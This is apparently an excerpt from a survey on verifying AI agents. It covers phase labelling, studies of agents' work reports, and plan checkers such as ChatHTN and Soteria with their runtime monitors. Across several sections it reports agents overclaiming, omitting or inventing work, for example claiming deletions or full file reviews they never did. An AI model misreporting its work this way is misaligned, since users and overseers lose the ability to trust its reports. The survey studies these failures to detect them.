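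Researchers also use different fixed lists of phases. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) separates exploration from navigation, where the four-phase plan has a single phase for both, and adds an "Unknown" category for actions that fit no other category. A sequence of phases can therefore be interpreted only with the list and rules that produced it.

Computed phases have an advantage as a level of explanation because the agent can't write a misleading one. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) displays them to people who are diagnosing coding agents. Across its 3,973 runs, the average trajectory of 35,664 lines becomes a graph of about 35 nodes, and a small evaluation found preliminary evidence that the viewer helps with diagnosis compared with reading raw logs. But the phases are the same for every bug, so users can't learn from "Patch" which behavior changed, as they could from a free-form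 step such as "accept 29 February in leap years".

The rules are also specific to coding, where a command and a file name often make an action's purpose fairly clear. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues propose extending the method to other kinds of work by writing a new list of phases and classifying actions with either new rules or a language model. On a travel site, clicking "Accept" might agree to a refund, take a credit or dismiss a cookie banner, and a rule based on the type of action could not distinguish them. A model that read the page might be able to, but it would have to interpret each click, and its agreement with people would need to be measured again.

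## Whether an agent's report matches what it did

An agent writes its report in its own words, unlike a phase label, which is computed. The report is a high-level description, written during or after the work, of actions the agent has already taken. No refinement mapping ties the report to those actions, so the model can write "refunded the card" no matter what it clicked.

Researchers have compared agents' reports with the files the agents changed, the logs of their tool calls, and the reasoning they wrote before acting. Each comparison misses errors that another would catch.

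### Omission, overstatement and invention

In the invented travel booking, the agent's report could mislead the user in several ways.

| Kind of false report | Sentence in the report | What happened | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I cancelled the booking and took a travel credit." | True, but the linked hotel is gone too | A record of everything that changed |
| Overstatement | "I refunded your card." | The agent did settle the refund, but as a credit | The result of the click |
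| Invention | "I checked that the booking was refundable." | The agent never looked at the refund terms | The log of actions |

If the log is complete, an invented action is the easiest mismatch to catch because it won't appear there. An omission is harder to catch because the log may have no record of what was left out, such as a hotel booking.

The boundary between overstatement and invention isn't sharp. Opening the booking could arguably count as a weak attempt at a check, which would make the third sentence an overstatement. A workable rule is to call a claim an invention if the agent took no action of that kind, and an overstatement if it took one that achieved less than reported.

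*AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark that tests tool-using agents under pressure. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during a Gmail cleanup and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX met authentication errors while working on an Amazon return and made up return identifiers, which a customer would probably take as proof of a return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a user had asked for on Spotify but gave up on the removals, and its report mentioned only the additions. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such reports occur.

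### Descriptions of code changes

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a title and a description, that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how far the descriptions written by five coding agents differ from the code. They studied 23,247 closed pull requests from permissively licensed GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, limited to the six most common types of task.

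They scored each one with the formula

s = 0.3·s_s + 0.4·s_f + 0.3·s_t.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first, s_s, compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second, s_f, checks whether the pull request changes the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as test files. The third, s_t, checks whether the wording fits the type of task. To set a threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, agreeing with a kappa of 0.892. The cut-off that best reproduced the "misaligned" labels was 0.61, and Gong and colleagues call anything below it highly inconsistent.

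By this test, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent, with large differences between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent | Accepted, if inconsistent | Accepted, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
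| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The researchers also sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned pull requests into eight types. The three most common account for 86.2% of them. The examples here are invented, apart from the quoted placeholder:

- *Phantom changes* (45.4%): the description claims a change that the code doesn't contain. It might state "adds a test for 29 February" when no test file changed.
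- *Scope understated* (22.0%): the description leaves out a significant change. "Fix typo in the date parser" might cover an edit that also alters how the program stores dates.
- *Placeholder or incomplete* (18.8%): the text is generic or unfinished, such as "I'm starting to work on it", which Gong and colleagues list as a warning sign for reviewers.

Phantom changes, where the report includes invented or overstated changes, made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Understated scope, where the report omits changes, was the largest group for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%).

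### What the threshold and the sample can hide

The weights make the score much better at catching some errors than others. A description that completely fails either the scope test or the task-type test but passes the other two scores 0.7, so it counts as consistent. Only a complete failure on file types is enough by itself to count as inconsistent, with a score of 0.6, just below the threshold. A one-line description of a huge change can therefore pass, although reviewers would most want to know about that kind of omission.

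No part of the score depends on what the code does. "Fix the crash on 29 February" would score well as a description of an edit to an unrelated branch of the date parser, because the length, file type and task type all fit. The score also can't be used to check a claim that all tests pass, since running tests leaves no record in the changed files.

The score misses many clearly misaligned descriptions. Its published precision (0.742) and recall (0.548) on the 600 labelled pull requests are consistent with 42 misaligned descriptions, of which it caught 23 and missed 19 among the roughly 570 it passed. If it missed the same share of the descriptions it passed in the whole collection, about 4.6% of all descriptions would be clearly misaligned instead of 1.7%. That estimate is rough because Gong and colleagues stratified the labelled sample by agent, task type and score, so it doesn't mirror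 the collection. The estimate also excludes partially aligned descriptions, which the 1.7% figure treats as aligned.

The overall rate also depends heavily on Codex, which wrote 72% of the pull requests. The shares of the eight types are biased toward mismatches that the score can detect, because the researchers selected 374 of the 974 pull requests they labelled by hand from those the score had flagged.

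The study also has no human baseline. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) offers a partial one. It reports that the similarity between a pull request's description and its commit messages was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. But commit messages are also part of the author's account, so an agent that misdescribed its code the same way in both would still score well.

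### Inconsistency and acceptance

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests and had only about eight of them accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, which narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to 20.

Copilot's figures may reflect abandoned runs more than bad descriptions. Gong and colleagues advise users to verify that agents actually commit their changes, and reviewers to check that pull requests aren't empty. If an agent writes its description first and then stops before committing any code, the description presents planned work as finished. Maintainers would reject an empty pull request however well it was described.

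The association held in a regression that controlled for agent, task type and the size of the change, so it probably isn't all due to Copilot. The study is observational, though, and a confused agent might write both bad code and a bad description.

Inconsistent pull requests also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for consistent ones. A few very slow cases seem to raise these averages. In the breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 merged inconsistent pull requests, the averages are about 34 hours for inconsistent ones and 13 for consistent ones.

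### Claims of work that the log doesn't show

Changed files can't show whether an agent read a document or ran a test, so other researchers have used the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve recent models five review tasks, such as auditing security or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each task covered between 100 and 519 files, and the researchers prompted the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as touched if the agent's tool output included at least one line found only in that file.

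Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the reports from those runs with the list of touched files. In 52.8% of them the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Four runs illustrate the verdicts:

| Agent and task | Files touched | What the agent reported | Verdict |
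|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, proofs | 1 of 240 | It had read all 240 proofs in full | Explicit overclaim |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, release check | 136 of 221 | It had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" | Omission |
| Claude Opus 5, release check | 167 of 221 | It had read about 100 files in full and searched the rest | Admission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proofs | 240 of 240 | It had read all 240 proofs | All files touched |

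The second report is literally true, but few readers would realize that compiling a module doesn't show its text to the model. In the last run, the model saw only 57% of the lines, so its claim to have read everything was also an overstatement. The run still passed the test because the test counts a file as touched if the model saw even one line of it.

The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew to look further.

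Telling agents to delegate part of the reading to subagents reduced the share of all runs with a misleading report from 46% to about 31%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but a user would care more about the share of all runs.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so their rates don't apply to ordinary work. When they ran the judge eight times on each incomplete run, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This shows that the judge was consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

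The best figure for ordinary work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions of real developers and checked each claim against the agent's earlier work. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The accuracy figures for their detector imply that about a fifth of the claims they could settle had the same problem. They checked only what the reports claimed, so a report that left out something important, such as a cancelled hotel booking, would pass.

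They also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Of these, 69.3% overstated success and 3.8% misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a mock client and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Every action in the two reports was real, so checking the logs for missing actions would have found nothing. Invented actions may be more common than 3.8%, because this collection includes only errors that users noticed.

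Other measurements also suggest that agents rarely invent test runs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps for which the author could parse the tool calls. *AgentSWE* (2026) found a subtler problem, in which agents vouched for code they had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that a program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. All nine unsupported reports in that part of the study claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the log. Admissions of failure therefore seem more trustworthy than claims of success.

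Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports make up a rising share of the problems that developers object to. But the overall rate of problems fell over the same period, so users may not be seeing inaccurate reports more often.

A checker with access to the log can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, also given the log but simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, found only 59.7%. The detector's better instructions evidently helped, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

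### True about the action, wrong about the reasons

Agents often explain why they did something, as in "I took the credit because the site offered no card refund". The log can confirm that the agent took the credit, but not why. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated the action from the reason in a poker simulator, where a formula gives a reference action for every decision.

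The formula compares a hand's *equity* with its *pot odds*. Equity is the hand's share of the pot, which the simulator estimates by playing out 500 random deals. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call, so calling 10 chips into a pot of 15 gives 10/25, or 0.40. The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang presents this rule as a fixed benchmark, not as optimal play.

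Wang first tested the link from stated decision to action. Some agents had to write their reasoning and then a line with their decision, followed by the action in a form the program could execute. Reading the decision from that line gave a very different mismatch rate from inferring it from phrases in the reasoning:

| Model | Mismatch, decision inferred from phrases | Mismatch, decision line |
|---|---|---|
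| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The higher figures are mostly measurement error. A sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" names two actions, and the software often picked the wrong one. Any study that extracts claims from an agent's prose could make the same mistake.

These agents almost always did what they had just said they would do. This is a much easier test than following a plan stated in advance, because the decision and the action were in the same reply, about a line apart.

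The link from reasoning to stated decision was much weaker. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 50 hands while writing down its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Its decisions matched the reference in 60.6% of 791 cases. Of the errors Wang could interpret, 19% came from a badly wrong equity estimate and 16% were borderline. In the other 65%, the model had plausible numbers and the right rule but announced a decision that didn't follow from them.

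In one of these, the model wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.25, and correctly calculated that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30, and called. In 97% of these misapplications, the rule implied a raise and the model did something more cautious, whereas arithmetic errors would presumably go in both directions. On average, its own estimate of equity was 0.22 above the threshold for raising.

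A checker that compared the decision with the log would find a match, because the model wrote "call" and called. But the rule it gave as its reason required a raise, so that rule can't have produced the call. Perhaps the model had learned from poker writing that such hands are often worth only a call. Calling might be better poker than following the rule, but the model's stated reason would still be wrong.

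Wang also reports that putting the rule in the prompt didn't improve play, and concludes that the models know the rule but fail to apply it. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent could follow the prompt exactly and still lose points. The prompt told agents to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the reference counted a call as an error if the gap was more than 0.05. The result on misapplied rules doesn't have this flaw, because the model wrote out the full rule, but that result comes from one small model and 50 hands.

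Bad reasons are easy to spot in poker because the rule and the numbers are on the page. In the booking example, suppose the agent reports that it took the credit because the site offered no card refund. If the log contains a page with a button for a refund to the original payment method, the reason is false. If there was no such button, the reason fits the facts but might not be why the agent took the credit, because it might have accepted whatever default the site showed.

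To find out, someone would have to rerun the agent on a page that did offer a card refund and see whether it chose that option. Wang cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that made this kind of controlled change by adding misleading cues to prompts. The models acted on the cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

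## Checking steps against their stated effects

An agent's final report comes too late to prevent a mistake such as a wrong refund. If someone has stated what a step should achieve, a checker can compare the result with that statement as soon as the step ends, or simulate the step before the agent takes it. The simplest checker is a language model that reads the page and answers yes or no to whether the step had its stated effect. Other methods add a test to a planner's task list or prove properties of a whole plan before it runs.

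### Asking a model whether the result holds

In its general form, this check is a function Φ(gᵢ, s′). It returns 1 if the effects of subgoal gᵢ hold in s′, the state the agent observes after working on gᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The postcondition judge of Aghzal and colleagues is one example.

The effects have to come from somewhere. In *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), which describes a robot controller, the planning model writes them into the subgoal itself:

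gᵢ = ⟨Targetᵢ, Changeᵢ, Criterionᵢ⟩.

The target is the object involved, the change is the intended transition, and the criterion is the condition for calling the subgoal complete. For "refund the card" in the invented travel booking, a model might write "the site confirms the refund" as the criterion. A page that reads "Your refund has been issued as travel credit" meets it, so the judge would correctly accept the step even though the card had not been refunded. The same page would not meet the criterion "the refund appears under the original payment method", but the model that misunderstood the step also writes the criterion.

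The largest test of such judges on single subgoals reports how often they agree with people, but not how often they wrongly accept a subgoal. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of recorded agent runs. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received each run in a single request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. For every step, it named the subgoal and decided whether the subgoal was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it. The best version, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, agreed with the human labels on the final status of 94.1% of subgoals. A second person, working independently, agreed on 95.6%.

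The judge's 94.1% agreement is close to human performance, but it can hide many wrong acceptances when most subgoals succeed. If agents had completed 85% of the subgoals, the judge could have accepted up to 39% of the unfinished ones (5.9 of every 15), or about 20% if half its errors were wrong acceptances. The scoring may also favour acceptance, because a subgoal counts as complete if the judge marks it so at any step. One mistaken verdict in a long run is enough, and the subgoal still counts if the agent later undoes the work.

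The judge was much weaker at recognizing subgoals that an agent couldn't achieve. It labeled the targeted subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. If the booking site offered no card refund, a judge that treated a refund as possible might accept the closest alternative instead.

Studies that judge whole tasks report wrong acceptances. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares a model's direct verdicts on web tasks with verdicts from check programs that a model wrote. *VeriCUA* (2026) makes a similar comparison for phone, desktop and scientific software, using a judge that reads images and text. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tests a verifier that accepts or rejects finished customer-service runs.

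| Source | Checker | Wrong results accepted | Right results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentProofBench* | Model's direct verdict | 31.7% | 98.6% |
| *AgentProofBench* | Generated program | 3.5% | 77.8% |
| *VeriCUA*, phone | Model's direct verdict | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| *VeriCUA*, phone | Generated program | 16.9% | 84.8% |
| *VeriCUA*, desktop | Model's direct verdict | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| *VeriCUA*, desktop | Generated program | 25.9% | 78.1% |
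| *VeriCUA*, scientific | Model's direct verdict | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| *VeriCUA*, scientific | Generated program | 21.7% | 72.5% |
| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, retail | Final verifier | 39% | 83% |
| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, airline | Final verifier | 39% | 59% |

Models that judge directly therefore accepted roughly one-sixth to one-third of wrong results. A subgoal has fewer requirements than a whole task, so the rates for subgoals may be lower, but they can't be assumed to be near zero. Having a model write a program to check the result doesn't reliably solve this. It helped greatly in *AgentProofBench*, though it also rejected more than a fifth of the correct results, and it made little difference in *VeriCUA*. The system *VeriCUA* is named after inspects the application before writing its checks and can decline to give a verdict. It accepted wrong results at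 roughly a quarter of the generated programs' rate.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it gets to read. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund to their card, but the database has no record of one. Judges in that study tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of completion. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk and gave a small judge only the request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical to that of the fault-free run. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs for these types, but it must have flagged the fault-free runs just as often, so these rates don't show that it could detect the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged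 every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. These were tidy, simulated faults, so a perfect score is unlikely on a real website.

### A verifier task in the planner's list

*ChatHTN*, the planner that queries ChatGPT when its methods fail, tests each decomposition without a judge. Like the legality criteria, it requires declared preconditions and effects for every compound task, but it compares them with the simulated state that results from the decomposition.

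The planner keeps a list of pending tasks, [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ], and a current state. If t₀ is an action, the planner applies it to the state. If t₀ is a compound task, the planner tries its methods. If none of them leads to a plan, it sends ChatGPT the task with its declared preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a decomposition. A second prompt turns the answer into a bare list of actions, a₁ to aₘ. The task list then changes as follows:

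- before: [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ]
- after: [a₁, …, aₘ, v(t₀), t₁, …, tₙ]

The added item, v(t₀), is the *verifier task*. It is an action whose preconditions are the declared effects of t₀, and it has no effects of its own. If t₀'s declared effects don't hold when the planner reaches v(t₀), the action can't run and the planner abandons that branch.

Suppose the travel booking has a method for "cancel the booking" but none for "refund the card". The modeller has declared that cancelling ends the booking and makes a refund due, and that refunding the card makes "card refunded" true. ChatGPT proposes accepting the default refund.

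| Task list | Simulated state |
|---|---|
| cancel the booking; refund the card | booking active, hotel active |
| press Cancel; v(cancel); refund the card | booking active, hotel active |
| v(cancel); refund the card | refund due |
| refund the card | refund due |
| accept default refund; v(refund) | refund due |
| v(refund) | credit issued |

The last verifier checks whether "card refunded" is true. It is false, so the planner drops the plan, which standard HTN planning would have accepted. No money has been lost, because the planner has only simulated the steps. On another attempt, ChatGPT might propose choosing the original payment method and confirming, which would pass.

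*ChatHTN* adds a verifier after hand-written methods too. Its developers were surprised that plans could miss a task's effects even when ChatGPT produced only a few of the decompositions and carefully written methods produced the rest. Those methods needed no verifiers when used without ChatGPT.

### What the soundness claim covers

The developers claim that *ChatHTN* is *sound*, which they define recursively. A plan satisfies the list (t₀, …, tₙ) if its opening actions, which decompose t₀, can run and end in a state s′ where the effects of t₀ hold, and the remaining actions satisfy (t₁, …, tₙ) starting from s′. Every plan the planner returns meets this condition however bad ChatGPT's suggestions are. Bad suggestions can only keep the planner from finding a plan, which may well happen even when one exists.

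The claim holds only if the table of actions describes what the actions really do, the starting state is right, and nothing else changes the state in the meantime. If a travel site changed its refund page, for example, the table would be inaccurate, and the planner could not detect this because it never looks at the site.

Soundness also covers a task's effects only when that task ends, not when the plan ends. For example, "refund the card" may pass its verifier before a later task, "settle the account", uses a method that converts refunds to credit. The plan is still sound, but the customer ends up with a credit. A verifier would catch this only if a task higher in the tree also declared "card refunded".

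The verifier for "cancel the booking" looks for an ended booking and a refund due. Both hold, so the plan passes, and the hotel reservation is gone. A test for such side effects would have to compare the state s before the step with the state s′ after it:

changed(s, s′) = (s \ s′) ∪ (s′ \ s).

The "press Cancel" step changes "booking active", "hotel active" and "refund due", but its declared effects omit the change to "hotel active". *ChatHTN* doesn't check for undeclared changes, and a verifier task can't do so because an action's preconditions refer only to the current state. The planner has the states before and after the step in memory, so comparing them would take little computation, but it would raise false alarms. In the delivery problems used to test *ChatHTN*, the declared effect of a truck transport is that the package has arrived, so every trip would trigger an alarm about the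 truck's new position.

The check also passes when the effects were already true. Suppose the customer received a card refund for a different trip last month, and the modeller recorded it only as "card refunded". The verifier for this month's refund then succeeds even if the agent does nothing. The version of the planner described by Xu and Muñoz-Avila in 2025 has *termination methods*, which replace a task with an action called "do nothing" whenever its effects are already true. These are useful because a task like "rescue the survivors here" has to stop when none are left. For the booking, though, the planner could return "press Cancel; do nothing", and the derivation would be sound even though nobody had claimed the refund. Tying the fact to the booking ("booking 12 refunded to card") removes the problem.

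*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) requires the model that writes the checks for each part of a task to include at least one that fails on the state before that part begins. This rule would expose plan steps whose stated effects already hold before they run, but a planner that adopted it outright would also reject steps that legitimately have nothing to do. The planner could instead run the verifier both before and after each step, and show the user "already done" rather than a tick if the effect was already there.

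### Experiments and learned methods

The developers tested *ChatHTN* with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, on one problem in each of three domains: package delivery, a household robot, and a drone that searches for survivors. They deleted one method at a time, then all the methods for one task at a time, and allowed up to five attempts because ChatGPT's answers vary. *ChatHTN* found a plan for every variant. All but five variants succeeded on the first attempt, and a delivery variant missing one of the methods for transporting a package needed all five attempts. When the developers made the problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed decompositions, and the planner rejected them all. The developers also describe a test with every method removed, which comes closest to planning by language model alone, but their results table doesn't include it.

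These results show that gaps in the knowledge base can be filled in small problems. They add little support for the soundness claim, which depends on the argument about verifiers.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila store ChatGPT's successful decompositions as new methods. After a decomposition a₁, …, aₘ passes its verifier, the system works out what must be true beforehand for the same actions to succeed again. It starts from the task's effects, Gₘ, and goes backwards through the actions:

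Gᵢ₋₁ = (Gᵢ \ add(aᵢ)) ∪ prec(aᵢ).

Each move backwards removes the facts the action makes true and adds its preconditions. For "refund the card", G₂ is {card refunded}. Confirming the refund makes that fact true and requires that a refund is due and a card is chosen, so G₁ is {refund due, card chosen}. Choosing the original payment method makes "card chosen" true and requires that a refund is due, so G₀ is {refund due}, which becomes the precondition of the new method. The system then replaces the particular booking and card with variables.

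The formula ignores facts that actions make false. In the rescue domain, a learned method for two survivors might therefore match the same person twice. The simulation would stop such a plan at the second pick-up because no one is left to pick up.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the learner on ten random problems in each of two domains, deleting one method at a time and running each problem three times. Learning reduced the calls to GPT-4 Turbo and solved at least as many problems as running without it, sometimes more, because each repeated query is another chance of a wrong answer. Success was low with or without learning when the highest-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan, which in these domains is about 21 to more than 70 actions long.

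The learned methods are poorly suited to explanations. Each breaks a compound task directly into a sequence of actions, because the prompt asks ChatGPT only for actions. A method learned for "transport the package" would list the loadings, drives and flights without an intermediate step such as "take it to the airport". The methods also don't generalize over quantity. If ChatGPT solved a case with two survivors, the system learns how to rescue exactly two.

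### Contracts for sub-plans

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) extends checking from one simulated plan to every path through a branching plan. The system is for agents that call tools, such as functions that read and change an airline's database, not for agents that click on web pages.

Each tool a has a *contract*, C = (Pₐ, Qₐ). The precondition Pₐ limits the inputs, and the postcondition Qₐ is what the tool guarantees about its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A *sub-plan*, which is a reusable procedure such as cancelling a reservation, also has a contract. It usually guarantees that the agent has either completed the request or safely denied it, and a parent plan that calls the sub-plan must provide for both outcomes. "Cancel the booking" therefore means "cancel it, or leave it unchanged because the rules forbid cancelling",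 which is more exact than the line an ordinary agent shows its user.

Company policy goes into separate formulas about the sequence of tool calls. Adapting one of their airline rules to the booking gives:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: ReadTerms. c′ ≺ c ∧ same booking ∧ c′ returned "refundable".

In words, a call that reads the refund terms of the same booking, and finds it refundable, must come before every cancellation.

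A language model drafts the tool contracts and formulas from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People then correct the drafts and check the policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formula. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas. A language model also writes the sub-plans, which are repeatedly verified and stored in a library. For each request, the planning model only has to combine these sub-plans.

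### What Soteria verifies before execution

A Soteria plan is a graph of states. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must hold for the agent to take it. The plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where it can't safely continue. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, receives a formula Σ(s) for each state s, which collects everything the plan knows on arrival there from earlier guards and tool guarantees. It checks three properties:

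- *Tool contracts.* A transition with guard g that calls tool a with arguments v must satisfy Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v).
- *Progress.* Execution must be able to reach every state, and at least one guard must hold when it gets there: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₖ.
- *Policy.* Every policy formula must hold at the end of every path.

In the paper's running example, a plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if that is 24 or less, and otherwise stops. Its tool calls are valid and it can't get stuck. But airline policy also requires checking that the passenger hasn't already flown, and the plan never does this. Dafny rejects the plan, and the planning model receives the failed formula and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan.

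When a plan calls a sub-plan, Dafny treats it like a tool, checking its precondition and assuming its guarantee without examining its steps. Refinement consistency therefore depends on whether someone has proved that those steps achieve the guarantee. He, Desai and colleagues call the sub-plans in the library pre-verified and don't list their guarantees among the method's assumptions, so Dafny presumably proves them. But the three properties above don't include this proof. In the booking example, a sub-plan called "refund the card" that accepts the default refund could satisfy all three if no formula mentions the card. The error would show up only when trying to prove the sub-plan's own guarantee, "card refunded or request denied".

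The stated assumptions are that tool contracts describe the tools correctly, that any reasoning the plan delegates to a language model meets its stated conditions, and that plans contain no cycles.

### What Soteria enforces during execution

The model that carries out the plan may ignore it, so a monitor checks every tool call before it runs. The monitor tests the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones, and blocks it if the extended record would break a formula. In the booking example, it would block Cancel until the agent had read the refund terms. After a permitted call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if they disagree, because the contract must then be wrong. Aborting doesn't undo the call, so if a refund tool issued a credit when its postcondition specified a card refund, the credit would remain.

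When the agent finishes, the monitor also checks formulas that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it.

In its usual mode, Soteria shows the agent the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. The agent may still make any tool call that violates no policy formula, such as looking up a second reservation halfway through cancelling the first. A run can therefore obey every formula without matching the plan a user approved. A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan.

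### Results and the weight of the formulas

He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 long tasks with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. For comparison, they ran the same models with no guard, with a model that judges each action, and with two rule-based monitors. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a formula, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

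| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

Soteria had no violations in any setting, as expected, because its monitor blocks actions using the same formulas that define a violation. Its completion rates are more informative, and they are impressive for Opus 4.6. With that model, none of the other methods completed more than 70.0% of airline tasks or 53.5% of retail tasks, even if violations don't count against them. On Toolathlon, Soteria lowered Opus 4.6's completion rate from 30.2% unguarded to 18.6%.

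Most figures come from a single run. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and one of the rule-based monitors averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

A test that added the parts of Soteria one at a time, again on airline tasks, suggests that verifying the plan achieves little if the agent can depart from it. With unverified plans, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 44% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 32%. With verification, the rates were 46% and 32%. Adding the sub-plan library raised them to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. The library did make it much easier to produce a verified plan, with 65 of 68 planning attempts succeeding, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

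"No violations" also means no violations of the formulas, which can differ from the policy. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One of Soteria's formulas requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed. An agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies both. People had checked these formulas against the policy and corrected others, but they missed this error. Models translate far less accurately without human help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning.

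### The checks compared

Applied to the booking, the three checks give different results for each step.

| Step and what happened | Model judge | Verifier task | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check refundability: never done | May accept, since the booking page is open | Passes, unless "terms known" is a declared effect | Blocks the cancellation, if a formula requires the check |
| Cancel the booking: hotel lost too | Accepts | Passes | Passes, unless a contract or formula mentions linked bookings |
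| Refund the card: travel credit | Depends on the criterion and the page | Rejects in simulation | Rejects, if the guarantee names the card and Dafny proves it |

None of them finds the hotel by default. Only Soteria readily handles the missing check, because its formulas cover the agent's actions as well as the resulting state.

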